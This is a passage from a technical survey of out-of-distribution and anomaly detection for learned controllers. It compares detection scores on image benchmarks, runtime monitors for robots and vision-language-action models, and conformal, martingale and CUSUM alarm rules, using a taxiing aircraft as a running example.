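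$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert \nabla \log p(x) \rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2 \log p(x)}$$

In the crude model, $T$ is about 1 for training images and 0.25 for images with half the contrast, so a detector that flags values far from 1 would catch the low-contrast images. On real images, SCOPED raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.09 to 0.81. But it scored 0.48, no better than chance, when the outliers came from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photos in other categories.

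Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on what one measures. In the crude model, an image whose values are all 1 has a typical length, but its average brightness is 55 standard deviations from its expected value.

Another explanation is that the models mainly learn relations between nearby pixels rather than the objects in the picture. Kirichenko and colleagues found this in 2020 for normalising flows, a type of generative model. Images of house numbers are smooth and simple, so their neighbouring pixels are easy to predict.

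Li and colleagues also give a reason that would apply even to a perfect generative model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is an outlier are

$$\frac{p(\text{outlier}\mid x)}{p(\text{normal}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{outlier})}{p(x\mid \text{normal})}\times\frac{p(\text{outlier})}{p(\text{normal})}$$

and likelihood supplies only the denominator $p(x\mid \text{normal})$. In their example, normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true density of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.86, whereas a badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92. That looks damning, but the wrong model wins only because the outliers happen to be on the right. If they had a mean of −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, and the true density would still reach 0.86. When nobody knows where outliers will appear, the true density is the safer choice.

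### Training with example outliers

Outlier exposure teaches a classifier to be unsure about things outside its classes. Engineers collect example outliers and add a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards the uniform prediction $u$, which gives every class the same probability. In operation, the detector can use ordinary softmax confidence.

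The benefit of outlier exposure depends on the example outliers. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure ($\alpha = 0.5$) and one without. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most sets of new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the example outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar classes, including blurred and noisy images. This is a serious drawback for a robust learner, because the network becomes less reliable in conditions it might otherwise have handled.

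Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

### Do these scores measure the right thing?

An engineer wants to know whether an input came from outside the training distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that classifiers cannot be used to find out. Low softmax confidence indicates uncertainty about which familiar label fits. A large feature distance means the features are unusual, but the network may never have learned the features that would distinguish an outlier. They call this a fundamental mismatch that a better formula cannot fix.

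Their clearest demonstration uses a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and it gave both nearly the same features.

They then measured how much information the features of larger networks contain. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and outliers, which no real detector could do in advance. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects outside the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, the classifier still had an error of more than 5% even with the largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a huge collection of images. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a linear classifier may miss a curved boundary that another method could use.

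More of the loss came from irrelevant features. Using the outliers to choose the best feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by an average of over ten percentage points across four networks. The best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose them once and reuse them for all outliers.

The outputs did no better. Across 14 networks and three sets of outliers, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 66.5% of the outliers. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the threshold accepted about 95% of the outliers, which were sentence pairs from image captions, so it did no better than flagging inputs at random.

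Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with different networks. In 19 settings, a linear classifier that had seen labelled outliers separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to normal data matched it. (One of his detectors had at first scored 0.33, because a class from the training data was among the supposed outliers.)

Theory suggests that the difficulty goes beyond classifiers. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that no method can learn the task in several general settings and gives conditions under which learning is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible if normal data and outliers overlap, but finds that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of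 learning. So a detector needs some restriction on what the outliers can be. Every score makes such an assumption and works if the outliers satisfy it.

There are two good replies to Li and colleagues. The first is that engineers may not care whether an input comes from the training distribution. As Guérin and colleagues argued, a monitor's job may be to reject wrong answers, and doubt about the label is useful evidence for that. For example, an OOD detector that flags a photo containing both a cat and a dog has raised a false alarm, but a classifier might mislabel that photo.

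The other reply is that the features don't have to come from a classifier trained only on the familiar classes. A network pretrained on a very wide range of images has probably learned to separate dogs from cats, even if the current task involves neither. Li and colleagues accept that such pretraining helps but say it doesn't remove the problem. Benchmarks are needed to measure how much it helps.

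Their warning about robustness is harder to answer. Designers build and train networks so that noise, blur and small movements don't change the output. The better this works, the less information the output carries about such changes. That is harmless as long as the answers stay correct, but a detector that must report the changes needs information from somewhere other than the output.

### Results on near and far outliers

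Researchers divide outliers into near ones, which resemble the training images, and far ones, which are obviously different. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, photos of other objects are near and images of house numbers are far. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods on the same sets of images. The table gives AUROC for some of these methods, with near outliers first.

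| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet (1,000 classes), near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.96 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.95 / 0.96 | not tested |

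ASH, which removes most of the weaker features before computing the logits, performed best of these on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method performs best everywhere. Outlier exposure scored highest on CIFAR-10, but both its example outliers and some of the near outliers in the test came from ImageNet categories. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, it raised the AUROC for near outliers only from 0.83 to 0.85 and slightly lowered the AUROC for far outliers.

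With 1,000 classes in ImageNet, similarity is hard to define, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the outlier sets into near and far by how difficult they were to detect. This grouping accounts for part of the gap in detection performance between near and far sets.

These figures are now history, mostly because the networks have improved. Barkley and colleagues took DINOv3, a recent family of image networks pretrained without labels, and applied the label-free Mahalanobis score to its features without any further training of the network:

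| Size of DINOv3 | CIFAR-10, house numbers (far) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (near) | ImageNet-200 (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.707 |
| Base | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.797 |
| Large | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.887 |

On the ImageNet-200 test, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.62 for the Mahalanobis score, using class labels and a much smaller network. That was one of the worst results in their 2023 comparison, but almost the same formula has now scored better than everything in it. The small DINOv3 already detected far outliers easily, and the larger versions did slightly worse on them.

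Barkley and colleagues also tested a more elaborate score, which applies the typicality test to features instead of pixels. On ImageNet-200 the two scores differed by 0.093 with the small network and only 0.005 with the large one. They conclude that the choice of score matters less as networks improve. They found a similar pattern in language, where the label-free Mahalanobis score for detecting unfamiliar user requests rose from 0.79 with BERT, an older model, to 0.90 with Qwen3-4B.

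That conclusion may not hold for every network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared scores on NINCO, a hand-checked set of near outliers for ImageNet. Averaged over many pretrained networks, relative Mahalanobis had a lower false-positive rate than softmax confidence (43% against 56%). But on DINOv2 its rate was 58%, compared with 35% for ViM, a score that combines features with logits. The score with the best average was therefore a poor choice for that network.

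Li and colleagues noticed that detection improved sharply when the large networks' pretraining data included the outlier classes. This is useful to an engineer because the detector works on more kinds of objects, but it makes the benchmark a poorer guide to performance on objects that are also new to the pretrained network.

Vision-language models place images and text in a common feature space, so a detector can compare an image with the names of the familiar classes. It needs no training images from the task. Some methods add "negative" texts, which name other things, and flag an image that matches those better. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 on NINCO and 0.97 on textures, which are far outliers. With the threshold at a 95% true-positive rate, the false-positive rate was 61% on NINCO and 18% on textures. (Papers differ on whether "positive" means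 familiar or unfamiliar, so these rates are hard to compare between them.)

Neither vision-only nor vision-language pretrained models are clearly better. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), nearest-neighbour distance on the vision-only model DINOv2 averaged 0.92 over four sets of outliers, against 0.91 for a simple score on the vision-language model CLIP. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) instead prompts a multimodal language model with a series of questions and reports improvements on near and far outliers, but its near tests use only 10 or 20 familiar classes.

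Harder tests also require detectors to accept familiar objects in altered conditions, such as a blurred dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* calls this full-spectrum detection. *AdaSCALE* (2025) reports that SCALE, a method closely related to ASH, reaches an AUROC of only 0.74 on far outliers in this setting. The taxiing aircraft's detector needs the same tolerance if the controller handles drizzle well, because flagging every drizzly image would stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

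Most of these scores also come from work on everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) tests on newer collections too, including OpenMIBOOD, which contains medical images. For methods that need tuning, it searches for new settings on each benchmark, and engineers who move such a detector to runway images should expect to do the same.

### Choosing a score

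The aircraft's builders still need the residuals described earlier to detect a strong side wind or a weak actuator. The label-free Mahalanobis score on a large pretrained network is a reasonable first choice for detecting a smeared lens or snow. It requires only the clear-day images the builders already have, and it doesn't require class probabilities, which the taxiing network lacks.

Some of the alternatives are too slow for the aircraft, which processes 20 images a second and so has 50 milliseconds for each. The diffusion likelihood score that Barkley and colleagues list needs 1,000 passes through the network per image, and one reconstruction method needs 10,000. Their own typicality test on features added about 5 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

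| What is available | Score | Extra computing per image | Shifts it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished classifier | Softmax confidence or energy | Almost none | New classes that leave the classifier unsure | Confident mistakes |
| Unlabelled normal images and a large pretrained network | Label-free Mahalanobis | One pass through the pretrained network | Near and far outliers | Changes that barely affect the features |
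| Labelled normal images | Mahalanobis or relative Mahalanobis | Very little | New classes, if the features separate them | Results vary between networks |
| Stored features of normal images | Nearest neighbour | A search of the stored features | Far outliers, irregularly shaped classes | Slow search, scattered classes |
| Names of the familiar classes only | Vision-language comparison | One pass through the vision-language model | Far outliers, some near ones | Conditions that are hard to name |
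| Time to train several networks | Ensemble disagreement | One pass per network | Inputs where training data were sparse | Shared mistakes |
| Unlabelled normal images and a generative model | Typicality or reconstruction error | From a few passes to 10,000 | Changes in contrast or texture | Near outliers, accurate copies of outliers |
| Example outliers and time to retrain | Outlier exposure | None | Shifts that resemble the examples | Less robustness to altered familiar inputs |

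## Monitoring a learned controller in operation

A detector that scores one image at a time does not account for the control loop, in which each command affects the next image and mistakes can compound. Suppose the taxiing controller gives a bad command for one image in 1,000 and the aircraft taxis for ten seconds, or 200 images. If bad commands did not affect later images, there would be an average of 0.2 bad commands per run. If the first one turns the aircraft to an angle that never appeared in training, and every later command is bad too, the average is about 19.

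*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) points out that detectors for single inputs and outputs don't fully describe failures of this kind. In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) argues that a detector should judge whole transitions $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, each made up of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed.

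### Sensory and dynamics anomalies

A smeared lens causes a sensory anomaly, in which the aircraft responds normally to commands but the images misrepresent its surroundings. If an actuator weakens instead, the images are still accurate but the aircraft turns less than it should, which is a dynamics anomaly.

Dietterich, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes a monitor with a separate model for each part. A sensor model $P(o_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of an observation in a given state, and a dynamics model $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state. Together they predict the next observation, and the anomaly score is its surprise:

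$$-\log P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t), \qquad P(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t)=\sum_{s_{t+1}} P(s_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})$$

Either fault can make the next observation improbable, so a high score doesn't show which one has occurred. The score's pattern over time may help, because the smear affects every image, even while the aircraft is parked, whereas the effect of a weak actuator grows with the steering command. A gyroscope would help more. The fault is probably in the camera if the gyroscope's readings match the commands but not the images, and in the steering if they match the images but not the commands.

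*ActFovea* (2026) uses a similar cross-check on robots, comparing motion in the camera images with joint readings and recent actions. The system triggered a safe stop in every trial in which the experimenters replayed a frozen image, although such an image can look normal on its own.

Mittag and colleagues measured how well fifteen detectors, trained only on clean runs, detect such faults. They trained ten controllers in each of six simulated environments, including a lunar lander and a humanoid. They compared each faulty run with a matching clean run at the same time step, to avoid rewarding scores that simply drift upwards during a run. The table gives AUROC for five of the detectors. PEDM and ACTI both use learned dynamics models. The last three columns are for the lunar lander alone.

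| Detector | Four common faults, all environments | Some readings shuffled in time | Motion suddenly amplified | Motion gradually amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of one state | 0.827 | 0.600 | 0.545 | 0.533 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.526 |
| One-step prediction error | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.686 | 0.633 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.932 | 0.790 | 0.729 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.805 | 0.724 |

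The Mahalanobis distance, which scores each state separately, did little better than chance when the motion changed. Delayed readings were even harder to detect, because an old reading is still plausible. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.504 on the lander, and even ACTI reached only about 0.68.

The high averages in the first column come mostly from sensory anomalies, since three of the four common faults corrupt the readings and only a stuck actuator changes the motion. The experimenters added the corrupted readings to finished recordings, so the controllers never reacted to them. On the runway, the controller would steer by the smeared images, and the resulting drift would give a detector more evidence of the fault.

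### Surprise under a learned dynamics model

In practice, a neural network usually predicts a mean $\mu_i$ for each reading, and either the network or a fit to its past errors supplies a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If the errors are Gaussian and independent, the surprise is

$$\sum_i \left[\frac{(o_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i\right]$$

plus a constant. The first term is half the squared normalised residual, so this is the learned counterpart of a plant-model residual.

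A large prediction error can also mean that a healthy movement is hard to predict, such as the moment when a foot touches the ground. Mittag and colleagues designed ACTI to correct for this. It has a forward model $q_f$, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reverse model $q_r$, which works backwards from the next state. They hoped that subtracting one log-probability from the other would cancel difficulty that affects both directions:

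$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

ACTI then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ is from its usual value at that point in a clean run, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

Mittag and colleagues' detector, which combines a forward and a reverse model, had the best average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, but the reverse model contributed nothing measurable. A version with only the forward model, and the same calibration and averaging, had an AUROC that was not significantly different and raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the forward-only version.

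Averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.040 but delayed alarms by four steps. Calibrating separately for each point in the run, instead of once for the whole run, added 0.009 and made alarms 16 steps earlier. Giving the models the action as well as the state added 0.010. That gain was probably small because these controllers nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so the action adds little information.

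Calibrating by time step works for simulated runs that follow a similar schedule. The taxiing aircraft reaches a given bend at a different time on every trip, so its builders would have to calibrate by speed or position instead. ACTI also raises too many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous steps, it flagged 12.8% of clean ones. That would be more than two false alarms a second at 20 steps a second.

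Ensemble disagreement did much worse on changed motion because it doesn't compare predictions with what happened next. Five models that learned from an aircraft with working steering will all predict a normal turn. Because they agree, the score stays low even if the aircraft barely turns. PEDM also uses an ensemble, but it compares sampled predictions with the state that followed.

### A monitor for a humanoid robot

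*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted probabilities to monitor a Unitree G1 humanoid, which updates its commands 50 times a second. The monitor was trained on normal movement in simulation. Its recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier readings, compresses the robot's recent joint and body measurements and predicts a mean and variance for each. The network reconstructs the current readings in three of the four tasks, but for walking at a commanded speed, a forward model that also receives the previous action worked better.

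RAPT raises an alarm when the surprise of any single reading, or the average surprise over all readings, is far higher than it ever was during calibration. The check on single readings matters because most faults affect only a few readings. If the surprise of one reading out of 100 rises by 10, the average rises by only 0.1. Using the largest deviation instead of the average improved the detection rate by 14.3%.

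Simulation tests of the RAPT monitor covered 15 kinds of fault, including sensor errors, changed physics and communication failures. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 0.5% of normal runs, RAPT detected an average of 72% of faulty runs across the four tasks. The best of four other detectors, an autoencoder with memory, detected 38%. RAPT used 1.6 ms of the 20 ms available at each step.

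Munn and colleagues then tested it on the physical robot in 15 normal runs and 63 faulty ones. The faults included pushes, extra loads and motor failures. They set the thresholds from just three one-minute normal runs.

| Monitor | Faulty runs detected (of 63) | Normal runs flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with a check on the range of each reading | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 1 |
| Autoencoder with memory | 18 | 2 |
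| Isolation forest | 16 | 2 |
| One-class neural network | 18 | 9 |

The gap in detection is too large to be due to chance. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because one flagged run in 15 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 32%. The false alarm came during a ten-minute run, so a robot that works all day might raise many.

The calibration data also affects what RAPT detects. With thresholds from simulation, it flags differences between the simulated and real robots, which revealed badly tuned wrist motors. Calibrating on the real robot removes alarms about constant differences, but any fault already present during calibration then counts as normal.

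### Distance from familiar images

Joint readings can't show that someone has put a hand in front of the camera. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) describes a visual detector for a robot arm reaching for a door handle. The detector scores each new image by its nearest-neighbour distance to the features of 3,700 normal images. The pretrained feature network worked better after further training on images from the task.

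In a test on 467 images, the detector raised an alarm on 82.3% of the anomalous ones, and 73.8% of its alarms were correct. That is 28 false alarms on 371 normal images, or roughly one a second at the detector's rate of 15 images a second. Motion blur caused many of them. The detector also missed collisions between the gripper and the door handle, presumably because contact hardly changes the view. Santhanam and colleagues suggest adding force or sound measurements.

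The detector was still useful. When it raised an alarm, the robot paused, then moved slightly, then restarted from a new position if the problem persisted. The robot reached the handle in 15 of 20 disturbed runs, compared with none of 20 without detection and recovery. The benefit was less clear with Octo, a general-purpose controller pretrained on data from many robots. Octo placed an object in a bowl in 15 of 25 runs, up from 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. Neither test included a robot that paused and restarted at random times, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the detector.

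### Learning only from successful runs

In imitation learning, a controller learns to copy human demonstrations. The demonstrations usually succeed, so engineers have plenty of examples of success but few of failure. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, which treats failure as a departure from successful runs. It works in two stages:

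1. A score model learns from successful runs what the observations, and in some versions the planned actions, normally look like.
2. Further successful runs provide a threshold that varies with time, and the detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds it.

The most consistent score came from a network that learned to turn observations from successful runs into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the noise vector the network produces for a new observation. An unfamiliar observation should give a long vector, but this is not guaranteed, and likelihood scores for images have the same weakness.

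Tests covered four simulated tasks, with 2,000 runs each, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, with 50 runs each. Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. Both figures use whichever score did best in each setting. An engineer would have to choose a score beforehand, so results in practice would probably be somewhat worse.

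With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most versions of the detector did worse on the real robot when the towel started out crumpled or had an unfamiliar colour. Some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Setting the thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but an engineer can't collect such runs before the conditions arise. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures.

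### Inconsistent plans and lack of progress

Many imitation controllers plan a short sequence of actions, carry out part of it and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. Sentinel, the monitor that Agia and colleagues built, checks whether the overlapping parts agree. If the controller plans $h$ actions and carries out $k$ of them, two successive plans share $h-k$ actions. The score is

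$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\ \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big), \qquad t = jk$$

where $\bar\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the distributions of the shared actions in the older and newer plan, and $D$ measures the distance between them.

The check compares distributions of plans because a controller that is working properly may have several good options. Suppose it can pass an obstacle on either side and chooses each side half the time. Two plans sampled at successive moments will then go to different sides half the time, even though the distributions are identical. If nearly all its plans go left at one moment and right at the next, the distributions differ sharply, and the robot may be about to hit the obstacle.

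A controller can also fail while acting consistently, for example by moving an object steadily to the wrong place. For these cases, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, based on a video of the run and a description of the task.

In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box. They succeeded in 41% of runs when the box size was outside the training range. The table shows how the checks performed in those runs.

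| Check | Failures detected | Successes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance (pretrained image network) | 100% | 0% |
| Diffusion loss on planned actions | 100% | 94% |
| Action consistency | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, one image | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, video | 69% | 95% |
| Sentinel (consistency and video) | 100% | 90% |

Feature distance was useless here because it flagged every run, detecting only that the boxes were unfamiliar. The diffusion loss, which measures how well planned actions fit the patterns the controller learned, did as well as action consistency. On another task, pushing a T-shaped block, only action consistency had a balanced accuracy above 90%.

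When the robots failed steadily instead of erratically, action consistency detected 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model increased this to 93% but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. In 20 runs with a real robot pushing a chair, action consistency detected eight of ten failures and the model detected nine. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm.

### Where the results conflict

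Xu and colleagues ran their own version of Sentinel's action-consistency check, without the vision-language model, and judged it much less favorably. It had the best accuracy in only four of 16 comparisons, and it usually raised the alarm after a successful run would have finished. It sampled 256 plans at each step, which took 1.45 seconds, whereas Agia and colleagues had described the computation time as negligible. Xu and colleagues' own score took about 0.04 seconds per step.

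The alarms come late because the score adds up over the run, and its threshold comes from the totals of complete successful runs. Suppose a healthy run adds 1 at each of 100 steps and the threshold is 110. If a fault at step 50 makes the plans 20% more inconsistent, the total doesn't reach 110 until step 100, when a healthy run would end. A fault that doubled the inconsistency would trigger the alarm at step 80.

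Results for feature distance also vary. It rejected every successful run with the unfamiliar boxes but did well when Agia and colleagues tested it on the T-shaped block, where unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure. Unfamiliar images were also a good sign of trouble in the door-handle experiment, because the experimenters chose anomalies that blocked the view or took the arm off course. Unlike those anomalies, the boxes test whether a detector can tolerate harmless novelty.

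Reconstruction worked better than forward prediction on three of RAPT's four tasks, while in the results of Mittag and colleagues, forward models beat an ordinary autoencoder by 0.911 to 0.861. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because that autoencoder processed one state at a time, whereas RAPT also uses earlier readings. A model with memory can detect an unusual sequence even if its output is a reconstruction.

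The detectors in all five studies learn normal behaviour from normal or successful runs, which limits what can be guaranteed about their performance. Agia and colleagues prove a bound on false alarms, but only for runs that resemble the calibration runs, and they note that guaranteeing that failures are detected would require examples of failure.

### Controllers built on large pretrained models

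A vision-language-action (VLA) model produces robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. Engineers usually fine-tune a large pretrained model on data from their own robot. The pretraining data are so broad that distance from them is a poor indicator of whether the robot can do the task, so *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures the Mahalanobis distance between the model's last-layer features and those from the fine-tuning data. It also checks whether overlapping plans are consistent, and combines the two checks because the features can reveal a failure even when the actions look consistent. Neither check needs failure data or a second model.

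If labelled failures are available, engineers can train a detector to recognise failure from the controller's internal features. *SAFE* (2025) feeds the final-layer features to a network that predicts whether the current run is failing. The network has only one or two layers to limit overfitting, because it is meant to work on new tasks too. Its performance still depends on the runs it was trained on. *SAFECAST* (2026) keeps the same kind of detector but changes the training and calibration data to prepare it for different conditions. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores individual moments to find when a failure began, which a label for the whole run doesn't show.

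Sampling hundreds of plans at each step would be slow with a large model, but some checks on the actions need less computation. According to *VLA-Scope* (2026), a detector called ActProbe uses a recurrent network to predict a run's success from the task instruction, the size of the actions and their consistency over time. For OpenVLA, a widely used VLA model, it measures consistency by the squared difference between successive actions. *VLA-Scope* itself predicts eventual failure from features of the actions, a running average of the model's internal features and a category for how unfamiliar the first image and instruction are.

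Dynamics surprise should remain useful however large the controller is, because it concerns the robot's body. A small model can compare commands with joint readings, and Mittag and colleagues measured a scoring time of 1.7 microseconds per transition for ACTI. Dynamics surprise is the best candidate for detecting a weak motor, which may leave both the images and the planned actions looking normal, but it can't detect that a robot is moving smoothly towards the wrong cup.

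The vision-language check can detect that mistake, but when Agia and colleagues tested it in 2024, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer. A robot that has put an object in the wrong bowl can wait that long for a correction, but the taxiing aircraft would roll 140 m in that time. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate.

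## Setting the alarm threshold and accumulating evidence over time

A 1% false-alarm rate per sample on the steering residual means 720 false alarms an hour on the taxiing aircraft. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector also misses more faults or catches them later. A detector can usually do much better by combining evidence from several samples before it raises an alarm.

### Most alarms are false when danger is rare

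Suppose 1 in 10,000 short windows of operation is dangerous, and a detector flags 95% of the dangerous windows and 1% of the safe ones. In a million windows, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because catching every dangerous window would add only five real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

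### Ranking a score among normal scores

A raw score, such as a Mahalanobis distance of 40, doesn't tell an engineer how often normal samples score that high. Conformal anomaly detection replaces the score with a rank. Engineers set aside $n$ normal samples that played no part in training the detector and compute their scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. A new sample with score $s$ then gets the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

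With 99 held-out scores, a new score above all of them has a p-value of 0.01. If four of them are at least as high as the new score, the p-value is 0.05.

A normal sample has a p-value of $\varepsilon$ or less with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so flagging p-values up to 0.01 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. This holds for any scoring method if the new sample and the held-out samples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable.

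The guarantee says nothing about detection. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it and catch no faults.

This false-alarm rate is also an average over all the held-out sets the engineers might have collected. With 1,000 held-out scores and a threshold of 0.01, the rate for any one set is usually between 0.5% and 1.7%. Since no p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$, limiting false alarms from single samples to one an hour would take at least 71,999 held-out scores.

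### Betting on small p-values

Ten p-values of 0.05 in a row are much stronger evidence of a fault than a single p-value of 0.01. A martingale test combines them by treating the detector as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on small p-values. The bets are fair, so the average wealth stays at 1 if nothing has changed. One such bet, the power martingale, updates the wealth $M$ after each sample:

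$$M_t = M_{t-1} \times \varepsilon\, p_t^{\varepsilon-1}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 125.

By Ville's inequality, if the bets are fair, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the monitor runs (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*). *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these tests, gives the example of an alarm level of 100, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%.

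The drawback is that the gambler's wealth usually shrinks while nothing is wrong, because its average of 1 depends on rare large wins. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it typically shrinks by about 18% per normal sample and is around $10^{-101}$ after a minute of normal taxiing.

Suppose the steering actuator then drops to half strength under a command of 1, which shifts the residual by two standard deviations. If the p-values rank the residual in the direction of the fault, the gambler needs about 8 seconds to win back the losses and reach 100. If the fault comes after an hour of normal taxiing, the gambler needs about 8 minutes. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the delay of standard conformal martingales can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

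One solution is to divide the initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times, with the gambler who starts at sample $k$ getting a share of $1/(k(k+1))$. The shares add up to 1, so the guarantee still holds for the total wealth. If the actuator fails after an hour, the gambler who starts at that moment has about one five-billionth of the initial wealth, but needs only about 20 samples, or one second, to bring the total to 100.

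Liu and colleagues use a version of this idea, as do Bhattacharyya and Ramdas. On synthetic data and altered ImageNet photos, Liu and colleagues' method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier conformal martingales when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples. On the aircraft, 8,000 samples is less than seven minutes of data. Liu and colleagues also prove that the detection delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the shift if the method is to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

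### The CUSUM rule

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule, which dates from 1954, deals with the accumulated losses more simply by never letting the evidence fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds the alarm level $h$. Here $z_t$ is the residual in standard deviations, with its sign chosen so that turning less than commanded is positive. Without this convention, a weak actuator would produce residuals of opposite sign in left and right turns.

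The constant $k$ sets the size of shift the rule is tuned to detect. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) give the optimal value as half the shift, so $k = 1$ for the half-strength actuator. The sum then tends to fall by 1 per sample in normal operation and rise by 1 per sample after the fault.

Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of samples until an alarm when the mean of $z_t$ is $\mu$:

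$$N(\mu) \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \mu - k, \quad b = h + 1.166$$

The term 1.166 corrects for the sum overshooting the alarm level. With $h = 5$, a healthy aircraft ($\mu = 0$) goes about 113,000 samples, or 95 minutes, between false alarms. The half-strength actuator ($\mu = 2$) triggers an alarm after about 6 samples, or 0.3 seconds.

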